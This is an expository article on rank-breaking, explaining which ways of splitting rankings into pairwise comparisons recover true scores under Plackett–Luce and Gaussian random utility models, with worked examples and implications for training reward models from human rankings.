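# Breaking rankings into pairs: when it gives wrong scores, and what this means for learning from human feedback

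## How are rankings modelled, and what does breaking them into pairs mean?

Rank-breaking estimates numerical scores from rankings. An analyst splits each ranking into pairwise comparisons (A above B, A above C, B above C), then fits a score model to the pairs as if they were the original data. Economists, psychologists and statisticians have long used score models to study elections, consumer choice and other subjects. Developers of large language models now use them to learn which responses people prefer.

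A typical case is InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI trained on human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected a ranking of between 4 and 9 responses for each prompt and trained a reward model on every pair in each ranking. A reward model is a network that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score; developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A slate (the set of responses that one rater ranks together) yields 6 pairs if it has four responses and 36 if it has nine. The training set had some 33,000 prompts and an order of magnitude more pairs.

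Those 36 comparisons all come from one act of sorting, and many of them follow from the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that a reward model overfits if the pairs from one prompt are shuffled into the dataset, so developers usually keep them in one batch and average them. A more basic question is whether the pairs give the right scores even with unlimited data. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, answered it for a broad family of ranking models, and their answer depends on which pairs one keeps. The alternative is to fit a model directly to the whole ranking. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists both approaches as current practice.

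### Scores plus noise

"Right scores" only make sense under a model that defines them. The usual choice is the random utility model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Each item has a fixed score θ. A rater perceives that score plus random noise and sorts the items by their perceived values. The noise is drawn again for every item in every ranking, so a good response usually ranks near the top but sometimes ranks lower.

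Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, contrast random utility with an older model from the Marquis de Condorcet. Condorcet supposed that a voter gets each pairwise comparison right with the same probability, above one half, independently of the others. Under his model, two items of similar quality are as easy to compare as two very different ones, and a voter can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random utility removes both oddities, because items far apart in score seldom change places and sorting items by score cannot produce a cycle.

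Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probability of any ranking, so only the differences between scores matter. "The true scores" therefore always means the true scores up to a common shift.

The remaining choice is the shape of the noise. Gumbel noise, whose density exp(−x − exp(−x)) is a lopsided bell curve, gives the Plackett–Luce model. If an item has weight w = exp(θ) and perceived value X, then T = exp(−X) follows an exponential distribution with rate w, like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a steady rate. Sorting perceived values from high to low is the same as sorting these waiting times from short to long, so the ranking is the order in which the events occur. Item A comes first with probability w(A) divided by the sum of all the weights. Exponential waiting times have no memory, meaning that the time already waited doesn't affect how much longer the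 wait will be. After the first event, the same rule therefore decides second place among the remaining items.

So there are two descriptions of one model, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give both. In one, a rater adds Gumbel noise to the scores and sorts. In the other, a rater picks the best item with probability proportional to weight, removes it, picks again from the rest, and so on down. If w(j) is the weight of the item in position j, a ranking of m items has probability

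w(1)/[w(1) + … + w(m)] × w(2)/[w(2) + … + w(m)] × … × w(m−1)/[w(m−1) + w(m)].

If three items A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, their scores are about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. To produce the ranking BAC, the rater first picks B from all three, with probability 2/7, and then picks A over C, with probability 4/5. Multiplying these gives the ranking a probability of 8/35, or 24/105. The same method gives the probabilities of the other five rankings.

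| Ranking (best first) | First pick × second pick | Probability, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4/7 × 2/3 | 40 |
| ACB | 4/7 × 1/3 | 20 |
| BAC | 2/7 × 4/5 | 24 |
| BCA | 2/7 × 1/5 | 6 |
| CAB | 1/7 × 4/6 | 10 |
| CBA | 1/7 × 2/6 | 5 |

Even when A has twice the weight of B and four times the weight of C, the "correct" order ABC appears in well under half of the rankings.

With only two items, the formula reduces to w(A)/[w(A) + w(B)], the probability that A beats B. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. In terms of scores, the same probability is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ(A) − θ(B)))), the logistic function of the score difference. Reward models normally use this formula, with the network's output for a prompt and response replacing the fixed score. As Fang and colleagues point out, comparisons on some prompts therefore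 also help estimate scores on prompts that have no comparisons.

The same fraction holds for two items inside a longer ranking. In the table, A ranks above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, or 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 cases out of 105. This is two thirds, the same as the 4/(4 + 2) that Bradley–Terry gives for A and B alone. A ranks above C in 84 cases, or 4/5, and B above C in 70. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves this for any number of items: the chance that one item ranks above another does not depend on what else is in the ranking. Hunter calls this property "internal consistency", which is unrelated to the consistency of an estimator, defined below. The property rests on Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that the relative odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are on offer.

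### Gaussian noise

Thurstone assumed that the noise was Gaussian (a bell curve), which is more natural for many kinds of error. Probabilities for pairs are still easy to compute. If each item's noise has variance 1, A beats B with probability Φ((θ(A) − θ(B))/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The probability of a whole ranking is harder to compute than that of a single pair. For the order ABC, the perceived value of A must exceed that of B, and the perceived value of B must exceed that of C. Both conditions involve the same draw of noise for B. A high draw makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier, so the probability of the ranking is not simply the product of the two pair probabilities. It is a nested integral over all the perceived values. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) writes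 out this integral for m items and names Plackett–Luce as the known exception for which it reduces to a closed formula. The reduction works because the largest of several Gumbel values is itself a Gumbel value, so all the competitors of an item can be treated as one. The largest of several Gaussian values is not Gaussian, so the same simplification does not work for Gaussian noise.

In their 2012 paper, Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted the Gumbel and Gaussian models to rankings of ten kinds of sushi and to votes on 15 candidates in a public election. With 50 rankings, the Gaussian model fitted both datasets better, including votes held back from the fitting. But it also had a separate variance for each item, which gave it more freedom to fit. It still did better under AIC, which penalizes extra parameters. Under BIC, which penalizes them more heavily, its lead on the sushi data was smaller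 than the spread between repeated runs. These results are decent evidence against assuming Gumbel noise by default, but they don't establish that the noise is Gaussian.

### The breaking graph

An analyst who breaks rankings into pairs has to decide which pairs to keep. Azari Soufiani and colleagues describe this decision with a breaking graph. Its vertices are the positions in a ranking, numbered 1 to m from the top. An edge between two positions means that the analyst keeps the comparison between the items in those positions in every ranking.

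Four graphs come up repeatedly. Full breaking joins every pair of positions. Position-k breaking joins position k to every position below it, so position-1 breaking compares the winner with every other item. Adjacent breaking joins only neighbouring positions. The fourth graph joins only the top and bottom positions. For three items, the graphs are as follows.

| Breaking | Edges | Pairs kept from ABC | Pairs kept from BAC |
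|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | A>B, A>C, B>C | B>A, B>C, A>C |
| Position-1 | 1–2, 1–3 | A>B, A>C | B>A, B>C |
| Adjacent | 1–2, 2–3 | A>B, B>C | B>A, A>C |
| Best against worst | 1–3 | A>C | B>C |

The graph's edges connect positions in a ranking, not particular items. Azari Soufiani and colleagues warn in the 2014 paper that two items can sit in positions with no edge between them in one ranking and still be compared in another, where their positions differ. For example, adjacent breaking drops the comparison of A with C when the ranking is ABC and keeps it when the ranking is BAC.

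If an analyst decides beforehand to compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the choice does not depend on how the rankings come out, so the remaining pairs fairly reflect how often A beats B and B beats C. With a breaking graph, whether a pair enters the data depends on the ranking itself. An adjacent breaking includes the pair A and C only when B is not between them, and how often B falls between them depends on which of the two ranks higher. In the example's 105 rankings, B falls between them 40 times with A ahead and 5 times with C ahead. The analyst is therefore selecting comparisons by their outcome, which can distort the odds.

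### What "consistent" means

An estimator is consistent if its output converges to the true scores, whatever they are, as the number of rankings drawn independently from the assumed model grows. Convergence here is in probability, which means that for any positive margin of error, the chance of missing by more than that margin goes to zero.

Consistency is defined assuming the model is true, so an estimator that is consistent for Plackett–Luce is not guaranteed to find the right scores if the noise is Gaussian or if raters disagree about what is good. Consistency also describes only what happens as the amount of data grows without bound. How close an estimator gets with a given amount of data is its statistical efficiency, which is a separate matter. For example, a program that ignores the rankings and always reports equal scores has no variance, but its scores stay wrong however much data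 it gets, unless the items happen to be equal. An estimator that uses only the winner of each ranking discards most of the information and varies a lot in small samples, but under Plackett–Luce it still converges to the true scores.

*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013), which introduced rank-breaking in this form, includes an experiment that isolates the second kind of difference. The experiment simulated 100 Plackett–Luce rankings of ten items and kept only the comparisons that involve one of the top k positions, for each k from 1 to 9. The resulting estimators are all consistent, but as k rose, the average error fell and the running time increased. More rankings would fix the imprecision of the small-k estimators, but they would not fix an inconsistent estimator, and may do some harm by making the analyst more confident in a wrong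 estimate.

The 2014 paper also applies the word "consistent" to a breaking itself, which can be tested by hand. For any two items, we count how often the first beats the second and how often it loses among the comparisons kept. A breaking is consistent if the expected ratio of these two counts equals the ratio over all rankings, for every pair of items and every possible set of scores. In the example, the ratio for A and B over all rankings is 70 to 35, or 2 to 1, so a consistent breaking must also give 2 to 1 for that pair. Full breaking always passes because it keeps every comparison. The authors prove that a consistent breaking, combined with their fitting procedure, yields a consistent estimator. The procedure is a version of the generalized method of moments, a standard technique in econometrics, and looks for the scores whose predicted win–loss ratios are closest to the counted ones.

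### Why anyone wanted pairs

The standard way to fit a ranking model is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed rankings most probable. Azari Soufiani and colleagues broke rankings into pairs because maximum likelihood was slow.

Fitting full rankings was very slow with Gaussian noise. The same researchers' 2012 method treats the perceived values as missing data. It starts from a guess at the scores, draws random perceived values that fit each observed ranking, re-estimates the scores from the draws, and repeats. On the election data this took 13.3 seconds per voter on an ordinary PC of the time, or about an hour for all 280 votes. Fitting pairs avoids the nested integral, because the probability that one item ranks above another under Gaussian noise is a standard function. In the 2014 tests, with 200 rankings of five items, the older method took about 1,021 seconds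 longer than fitting all the pairs.

The computational case for breaking rankings into pairs is weaker for Plackett–Luce than the 2013 paper suggests. The paper compares it with Hunter's algorithm, which improves the weights in small steps that never lower the likelihood. Hunter acknowledges that algorithms of this type slow down near the answer and often need several hundred rounds. The 2013 paper estimates that each round takes on the order of m³n operations for n rankings of m items, while counting all the pairs takes m²n and is done only once. But in Hunter's own test, on the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season with 83 drivers, the algorithm finished in 26 rounds and 220,000 arithmetic operations. That is five or six operations per finishing place per round, far fewer than the cubic estimate implies. An implementation that keeps running totals of the remaining weights needs only about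 mn operations a round, so part of the measured gap probably came from the code.

Speed is still an argument for breaking rankings into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) for the result that, with the same rankings, a rank-breaking method can need less computation than Plackett–Luce fitting and also perform better empirically.

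Speed is also the reason for dropping pairs. Counting every pair takes on the order of m²n steps, while adjacent or position-k breaking takes on the order of mn, and with enough rankings the counting becomes the bottleneck. If the model holds and the rankings are complete, using all the pairs leads to the true scores, with either Gumbel or Gaussian noise. Many smaller selections lead to wrong scores, including natural choices such as comparing only neighbours or only the best with the worst.

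## Which pairs recover the true scores under the Plackett–Luce model?

Under the Plackett–Luce model, a breaking recovers the true scores if, for each position in the ranking, it compares the item there with every item below it or with none of them. Every other breaking gives wrong odds for at least some sets of weights. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved in 2013 that breakings that follow this rule work, and in 2014 that no others do. Their proofs assumed a different fitting method, but Zhao and Xia later proved the same rule for likelihood fitting, which reward models use.

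### From counts to weights

The 2013 algorithm counts pairs and then solves a set of linear equations for the weights. Suppose the data D are two rankings, ABC and BCA, and the analyst keeps every pair. A and B beat each other once, A and C beat each other once, and B beats C twice. The algorithm divides these counts by the number of rankings and arranges them in a matrix P(D), with the result for i beating j in row i and column j. Each diagonal entry is minus the number of times that item loses per ranking.

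| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | −3/2 |

The last step is to find positive weights γ that sum to 1 and satisfy P(D)γ = 0. For example, the first row gives the equation −γ(A) + ½γ(B) + ½γ(C) = 0. The solution is γ = (1/3, 5/9, 1/9), so the estimated weights of A, B and C are in the proportion 3 : 5 : 1.

In each row, an item's losses multiplied by its own weight must equal the sum of its wins, each multiplied by the opponent's weight. A win over a strong item therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one.

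The true weights satisfy these equations on average. When every ranking yields one comparison of A and B, A wins it with probability γ(A)/[γ(A) + γ(B)]. Multiplying this probability by B's weight gives γ(A)γ(B)/[γ(A) + γ(B)], and multiplying B's probability of winning by A's weight gives the same number. The two terms cancel for every pair, so each row sums to zero.

A method of moments chooses the parameters for which the model's predicted averages match the averages in the data. When no parameters give an exact match, the generalized version minimizes the squared mismatch. Here, every loss for one item is a win for another, so each column of the matrix sums to zero. An exact solution therefore always exists, although some of its weights may be zero.

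The same equations describe a random walk that moves from item j to item i at a rate equal to how often i beats j. This walk is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. It leaves weak items quickly and stays longer on strong ones. In the long run, moves into each item balance moves out of it, and this balance is the equation P(D)γ = 0. The long-run share of time spent on each item is the walk's stationary distribution.

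Negahban, Oh and Shah had already used such a walk in 2012 in Rank Centrality, an algorithm for separate pairwise comparisons. Azari Soufiani and colleagues showed that Rank Centrality is itself a method-of-moments estimator for the Bradley–Terry model. When a reviewer described their own algorithm as computing a stationary distribution, they replied that they used moments rather than Markov chains. The equations are the same either way, but the moments view helps because econometricians had already worked out general conditions under which such estimators are consistent.

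The walk gives a unique set of positive weights only if the walker can get from every item to every other. If A wins all its comparisons, the walker eventually reaches A and never leaves, so A gets all the weight. Under full breaking, this is the condition Lester Ford identified in 1957 for maximum likelihood to have a unique answer. The problem disappears with enough data, since under the model even the weakest item sometimes wins.

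*Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett-Luce Models* (2015) chooses the walk's rates differently to reach the maximum likelihood estimate itself. It divides each win by the total estimated weight of the items available when the rater made that choice, and updates the rates as the estimated weights change. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that this walk converges to the maximum likelihood weights from any starting point. The 2013 algorithm counts every win equally, so it needs to solve its equations only once.

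### The odds condition

When the analyst keeps only some pairs, the matrix contains only those pairs. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the estimator is then consistent if and only if, for every two items i and j,

(probability that i beats j in a kept pair) / (probability that j beats i in a kept pair) = γ(i)/γ(j).

Among the kept comparisons of any two items, the odds that one beats the other must equal the ratio of their true weights. If they do, the two terms for each pair still cancel, no matter how often the pair enters the data. In the example with weights 4, 2 and 1, position-1 breaking compares A with B in 90 of every 105 rankings and B with C in 45, and it still gets the odds right for both pairs.

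Three positions allow seven different breakings. The table gives the odds that each one produces in this example, with the counts out of 105.

| Positions compared | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *True ratio of weights* | *2* | *4* | *2* |
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 (full) | 70/35 = 2 | 84/21 = 4 | 70/35 = 2 |
| 1–2, 1–3 (position-1) | 60/30 = 2 | 60/15 = 4 | 30/15 = 2 |
| 2–3 (position-2) | 10/5 = 2 | 24/6 = 4 | 40/20 = 2 |
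| 1–2, 2–3 (adjacent) | 50/29 ≈ 1.72 | 44/16 = 2.75 | 46/25 = 1.84 |
| 1–2 | 40/24 ≈ 1.67 | 20/10 = 2 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| 1–3, 2–3 | 30/11 ≈ 2.73 | 64/11 ≈ 5.82 | 64/30 ≈ 2.13 |
| 1–3 | 20/6 ≈ 3.33 | 40/5 = 8 | 24/10 = 2.4 |

Position-2 breaking is one of the three that work, although it leaves out the winner of every ranking and compares only the two losers. Comparing the winner with the runner-up gives badly wrong odds, even though it looks more informative.

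Adjacent breaking makes the items look more alike than they are, because it drops a larger share of the stronger item's wins. Between A and B, it keeps 83% of B's wins but only 71% of A's. The effect is largest for the most unequal pair, A and C, where it keeps 76% of C's wins but only 52% of A's.

No set of weights can produce all three adjacent odds. If A has 1.72 times the weight of B, and B has 1.84 times the weight of C, then A should have about 3.17 times the weight of C, but the kept pairs give 2.75. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry fit converges to scores of about 1.07 for A and 0.57 for B, with C fixed at 0, and the 2013 equations give 1.07 and 0.55. The true scores are 1.39 and 0.69. The Bradley–Terry fit predicts that A beats C about 74.5% of the time, but the true figure is 80%.

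If the analyst keeps only positions 1 and 2, the error is larger and harder to notice. The kept pairs have odds of 5/3, 2 and 6/5, which a Bradley–Terry model with weights of 10, 6 and 5 reproduces exactly. Checking the model's fit on those pairs therefore cannot show that the true weights are 4, 2 and 1.

### Why position-k breaking works

The proof treats the ranking as a series of picks, from the top position down. Let R be the set of items that remain just before the rater fills position k. The rater picks A from R with probability w(A)/W(R), where W(R) is the total weight of the items in R.

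Position-k breaking compares the item that the rater picks with each other item in R, and nothing else. It records a win for A over B exactly when R contains both items and the rater picks A, and likewise for B over A. For any R that contains both, the odds of A beating B are therefore w(A)/W(R) to w(B)/W(R), which simplifies to w(A) to w(B).

The odds of A beating B are the same for every R that contains both items, so averaging over R doesn't change them, even though the distribution of R depends on all the weights. If S is the expected value of 1/W(R), counted as zero for rankings in which A or B has already been chosen, then A's expected wins are w(A) × S and B's are w(B) × S. Their ratio is w(A)/w(B), because S cancels.

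In the example with k = 2, A and B both remain after the first pick only if the rater picked C, which has probability 1/7. W(R) is then 4 + 2 = 6, so S is 1/42. A's expected wins are 4/42, or 10 in 105, and B's are 2/42, or 5 in 105. These match the table.

The argument fails if the breaking compares position 1 only with position 2. To record a win for A over B, the rater must pick A and then immediately pick B. With W as the total weight of all the items, the probability is w(A)/W × w(B)/[W − w(A)]. The probability of picking B and then A is w(B)/W × w(A)/[W − w(B)]. In the ratio of the two, the product w(A)w(B) cancels, leaving

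[W − w(B)] / [W − w(A)].

For weights 4, 2 and 1, this is (7 − 2)/(7 − 4) = 5/3. In longer rankings the ratio usually gets closer to 1, because each item makes up a smaller part of the total. If A and B have weights 4 and 2 and compete with eight items of weight 1, the odds are 12 to 10. Comparing the winner with the runner-up then makes A and B look almost equal, even though A has twice B's weight.

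### Combining breakings

If two breakings share no edges and both give odds of 2 to 1 for A over B, pooling their comparisons also gives odds of 2 to 1, because the wins and losses add. Likewise, if one consistent breaking contains another, the remaining edges form a consistent breaking. Combining a consistent breaking with an inconsistent one that shares no edges with it therefore always gives an inconsistent breaking, because if the result were consistent, removing the consistent part would show that the other part was consistent too.

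Full breaking is the union of the position-k breakings for every position but the last, so these rules give a second proof that it is consistent. The union of the first k of them, which the 2013 paper calls top-k breaking, compares each of the top k items with everything below it. Subtracting top-k breaking from full breaking leaves only the pairs among the items ranked below position k, so the breaking that uses just those pairs must also be consistent.

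One of the paper's reviewers asked why the top and bottom versions were not mirror images. Azari Soufiani and colleagues replied that a mirrored version would not be consistent, and the example supports this. The mirror image of position-1 breaking compares the last item with everything above it (edges 1–3 and 2–3 in the table). It gives A odds of about 5.82 against C instead of 4.

An analyst who has complete rankings of nine responses can recover the true scores by keeping all the pairs among the worst four in each ranking and no others. Keeping only the pairs among the best four does not work, because it drops the comparisons between those four and the other five. Developers may be more tempted to keep the pairs among the best four, because they often care most about the best responses.

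### Why no other breakings work

The 2013 paper left open whether other consistent breakings exist. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved in 2014 that a breaking is consistent for Plackett–Luce if and only if it is a union of position-k breakings. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) restates this condition as a requirement that a position with an edge to any lower position must have an edge to every lower position.

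Very few breakings meet this condition. The only choice is whether to include the position-k breaking for each position k except the last, which gives 2^(m−1) − 1 consistent breakings for m positions. For four items, 7 of the 63 possible breakings are consistent. For nine items, 255 of almost 69 billion are.

The proof is by induction. It establishes the rule for three items, then shows that if the rule holds for m − 1 items, it also holds for m. The table above settles the three-item case. A consistent breaking must give the right odds for all weights, so one failure rules it out. Four of the seven breakings fail for weights 4, 2 and 1, and the other three are unions of position-k breakings.

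For the inductive step, take any consistent breaking of m positions. Suppose one item has such a large weight that it nearly always comes first. The other items then fill positions 2 to m, and their order follows a Plackett–Luce model. Only the edges among positions 2 to m compare these items with each other. If there are any such edges, they must form a consistent breaking of m − 1 positions, which is a union of position-k breakings by the induction assumption.

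Now suppose that one item has such a small weight that it nearly always comes last. The same reasoning applies to positions 1 to m − 1, so position 1 has edges either to all of positions 2 to m − 1 or to none of them.

Only the edge between the top and bottom positions is left to check. If position 1 has edges to all the middle positions but not to the bottom, adding the missing edge would complete the union of position-k breakings and give a consistent breaking. The missing edge would then be the difference between two consistent breakings, so it would have to be consistent by itself. If position 1 has an edge to the bottom but to none of the middle positions, removing that edge leaves either a union of position-k breakings or nothing, so the edge would again have to be consistent by itself.

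But an edge between the top and the bottom is not consistent by itself. In a counterexample from Zhao and Xia, one item has weight 2 and the other m − 1 items have weight 1. The heavy item comes first with probability 2/(m + 1) and last with probability 2/[m(m + 1)]. The light items are interchangeable, so the heavy item's odds against any one of them are the ratio of these probabilities, m to 1, instead of the correct 2 to 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so position 1 must have edges to every lower position or to none.

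The 2014 theorem is about the odds among the kept pairs. The paper proves that correct odds make its fitting procedure consistent, but it only conjectures that wrong odds make it inconsistent, because errors in different pairs could in principle cancel. Later work ruled this out for likelihood fitting.

### Fitting by likelihood

Developers usually train a reward model by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each observed comparison. This treats the pairs from one ranking as if they were independent. It is an example of composite likelihood, a statistical technique that multiplies the probabilities of small pieces of the data and maximizes the product, even though the pieces overlap.

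Zhao and Xia study a flexible version in which some comparisons count more than others. An analyst can assign a multiplier to each edge of the breaking graph, and another to each pair of items. (They call both of these weights, a word that here already means the exponential of a score.) The analyst then chooses the scores that maximize the sum, over all ordered pairs of items i and j, of

κ(i,j) × c(i,j) × ln p(i,j).

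Here κ(i,j) is the number of times per ranking that i beats j among the kept pairs, multiplied by the edge multiplier c(i,j), and p(i,j) is the probability that i beats j under the candidate scores. If every multiplier is 1, maximizing this sum is the same as minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss.

At the maximum, the slope of the sum is zero in every direction. If c(i,j) = c(j,i), the contribution of one pair to the slope for item i is proportional to

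κ(i,j) − [κ(i,j) + κ(j,i)] × p(i,j).

This term is zero when the predicted probability of a win equals the actual share of wins. If the kept pairs have the right odds, every such term is zero at the true scores. The 2013 algorithm has the same condition, although its equations are different.

Zhao and Xia first prove that the estimator is consistent if and only if the true scores are the only point at which the expected slope is zero. They then prove that, for Plackett–Luce with the same c for all items, this happens only if the breaking is a weighted union of position-k breakings. In such a breaking, all edges from a position to lower positions have the same multiplier, but different positions may have different multipliers, including zero. Khetan and Oh had already proved that such breakings make the estimator consistent.

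If c varies between items, it must also be symmetric and connected. Symmetry keeps the odds intact by counting a win of i over j as much as a win of j over i. To be connected, c must link any two items through a chain of pairs with positive multipliers. Otherwise, the data can't determine the difference between some items' scores. In their experiments, Zhao and Xia vary c to give more influence to pairs of items whose scores are close.

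Under these conditions, several common adjustments don't bias the scores. Averaging the loss over all the pairs in a slate gives every edge the same multiplier. Keeping a random half of the pairs, drawn afresh for each ranking without regard to position, changes the expected counts in the same way as halving every multiplier. An analyst can therefore sample pairs at random to save computation.

Giving more influence to pairs that are far apart in the ranking can produce wrong scores. A developer might do this believing that raters are surer of such comparisons, but it gives different multipliers to edges from the same position. In the example, if the comparison of positions 1 and 3 counts double, A's odds against C rise from 4 to 124/26, or about 4.8, and its odds against B rise from 2 to about 2.2.

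Different permitted multipliers can also give different scores on a small dataset. If the data are ABC and its reverse, CBA, full breaking gives all three items the same score, because each beats each of the others once. For the same two rankings, Zhao and Xia use a multiplier of 1/3 for edges from position 1 and 1/2 for the edge from position 2. B then gets 1.5 times the score of A or C, because its wins come from position 2 and its losses from position 1. Both methods converge to the same scores as the number of rankings grows, if the model is true.

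*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) gives another explanation of why the fit works for full breaking, by showing that it chooses the scores for which each item's predicted average rank equals its observed average rank. An item's rank is one plus the number of items above it, so predicting its average rank requires only the probabilities for pairs. In the example, A loses to B with probability 1/3 and to C with probability 1/5, so its predicted average rank is 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, or about 1.53. A's observed average rank over the 105 rankings is the same.

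Han and Xu also cover datasets in which each rater ranks a small slate from a large pool of items that grows with the data. Slates may vary in size, as long as their size has an upper limit and does not depend on the scores. If the scores are bounded and the slates cover the pool evenly, the largest error in any item's estimated score goes to zero when the number of slates per item grows faster than the cube of the logarithm of the number of items. This holds for both full breaking and direct maximum likelihood.

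These theorems assume that each item's score can be set independently. A reward model instead computes scores with a network, and each response often appears in only one slate. The theorems therefore show which scores minimise the loss when data are plentiful, but they do not guarantee that a network will learn those scores.

Khetan and Oh attribute the inconsistency of rank-breaking to the dependence between pairs from the same ranking, which rank-breaking ignores. This can't be the whole explanation for complete rankings, because full breaking ignores the same dependence and still converges to the true scores. Ignoring the dependence affects how precise the estimates are, but the bias comes from keeping or dropping comparisons according to how the ranking turned out. When Khetan and Oh write that full breaking is inconsistent, they are discussing partial rankings.

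### The 2013 experiments

Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested full and adjacent breaking on up to 1,000 synthetic rankings of ten items. They drew the true weights at random, generated rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, and repeated the procedure 1,840 times. For comparison, they ran ten rounds of Hunter's maximum likelihood algorithm. They measured the squared error of the weights and the Kendall correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 according to how many pairs of items the estimate orders correctly.

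Adjacent breaking did worst on both measures, as the theory predicts. Full breaking did slightly better than Hunter's algorithm, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case. This is surprising because, with enough data, no well-behaved estimator should beat maximum likelihood when the model is true. The paper reports that Hunter's algorithm converges within ten rounds, but iterative algorithms of this kind can converge slowly, and it may have stopped short of the maximum. The result is therefore weak evidence that full breaking is as accurate as a fully converged maximum likelihood fit.

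Khetan and Oh later compared the 2013 algorithm with likelihood fitting on pairs. They simulated raters who each ranked 128 items from a pool of 1,024 and revealed only the top of the ranking. The 2013 algorithm was about four times faster on average but had a larger error, even with improved multipliers.

The 2013 paper also used a real dataset, in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The true weights are unknown, so the paper used the output of Hunter's algorithm on all 5,000 rankings as the reference values. It then compared these with each method's estimates from samples of various sizes. Hunter's algorithm came closest, followed by full breaking, while adjacent breaking did not converge to the reference values.

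This test was bound to favour Hunter's algorithm, since its own output was the standard. A reviewer objected to this and to the use of a dataset that the model fits poorly. Azari Soufiani and colleagues answered that the model fitted the sushi data better than it fitted a voting dataset they had, and that they knew of no public data that it was likely to fit better. When the model is wrong, full breaking and maximum likelihood can converge to different scores, and neither set is "true" in the sense the theorems require. So the sushi results don't establish which method is better. The synthetic results are better evidence against adjacent breaking, because the true weights are known in those tests.

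Another reviewer pointed out that the experiments used many rankings of few items, while applications such as combining search results often involve few rankings of many items. The authors agreed that the point was reasonable and replied that most statistical work on the problem made the same choice. Reward-model datasets are closer to these applications than to the experiments.

Adjacent breaking was the fastest method in the experiments, followed by full breaking. Even a single round of Hunter's algorithm took longer than either. After counting the pairs, the 2013 algorithm must still solve its equations. With the fastest matrix methods considered, this takes on the order of m^2.376 operations, regardless of the number of rankings.

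Speed is nevertheless a poor reason to choose adjacent breaking. Top-k breaking is consistent and takes on the order of (m + k)kn operations for n rankings, so for a small fixed k its running time grows no faster than that of adjacent breaking. With ten items, adjacent breaking keeps 9 of the 45 pairs in each ranking, position-1 breaking also keeps 9, and top-3 breaking keeps 24. Khetan and Oh note that an inconsistent method can still be more accurate in small samples if its estimates vary less. This advantage disappears as the data grow.

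## What changes when the noise is not Gumbel?

Full breaking, which uses all the pairs, still recovers the true scores when the noise has another shape, as long as the analyst knows that shape. Most of the smaller selections of pairs that work under Plackett–Luce no longer do, and none of them work with Gaussian noise. If the analyst doesn't know the shape, full breaking still gives the right order of the items, but not the exact gaps between their scores.

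### Why full breaking works for any noise

The 2014 results of Azari Soufiani and colleagues cover the location family, the random utility models in which the analyst knows the shape of each item's noise and only the scores are unknown.

A ranks above B whenever A's perceived value is higher than B's. Other items can land above, below or between the two without changing their order. Each item's noise is independent of the rest, so A ranks above B as often in a ranking of nine items as in a ranking of two.

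Position-k breaking also relies on Luce's choice axiom, which Gumbel noise satisfies. Full breaking doesn't need it.

Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, give the probability that A beats B for any noise distribution that the items share:

P(x) = ∫ F(x + z) f(z) dz.

Here x is A's score minus B's, f is the density of the noise, and F(t) is the probability that the noise is below t. When A's noise is z, F(x + z) is the probability that B's noise is low enough for A to win.

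For Gumbel noise the integral is the logistic function of x, and for Gaussian noise with variance 1 it is Φ(x/√2). If the Gaussian noise has variance s² for A and t² for B, the integral is Φ(x/√(s² + t²)).

If the noise can take any value, P(x) rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the gap x grows, so each win rate corresponds to exactly one gap. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, for example, an 80% win rate means a gap of 1.19. As the number of rankings grows, the observed win rates approach the true probabilities, so the gaps calculated from them approach the true gaps.

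### The 2014 algorithm

With many items, the observed win rates rarely fit any single set of scores exactly, so the algorithm looks for the scores that fit best. For every two items i and j it computes a mismatch,

X(i,j) × P(j beats i) − X(j,i) × P(i beats j),

where X(i,j) is the number of kept wins of i over j per ranking, and the probabilities come from the candidate scores. The mismatch is zero when the predicted odds equal the observed odds. The algorithm chooses the scores that minimize the sum of the squared mismatches. By contrast, the 2013 equations add up the mismatches for each item and set the totals to zero.

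A consistent breaking makes this estimator consistent, provided the noise densities are continuous. At the true scores, every mismatch is zero on average. No other scores achieve this, because the predicted odds for each pair rise with the gap between the two scores and so match the true odds at only one gap. The rest of the proof checks Lars Peter Hansen's standard conditions from 1982 and assumes the scores are bounded. Items may have noise of different shapes or variances, but the analyst must know those shapes and variances. The paper leaves unknown variances to future work.

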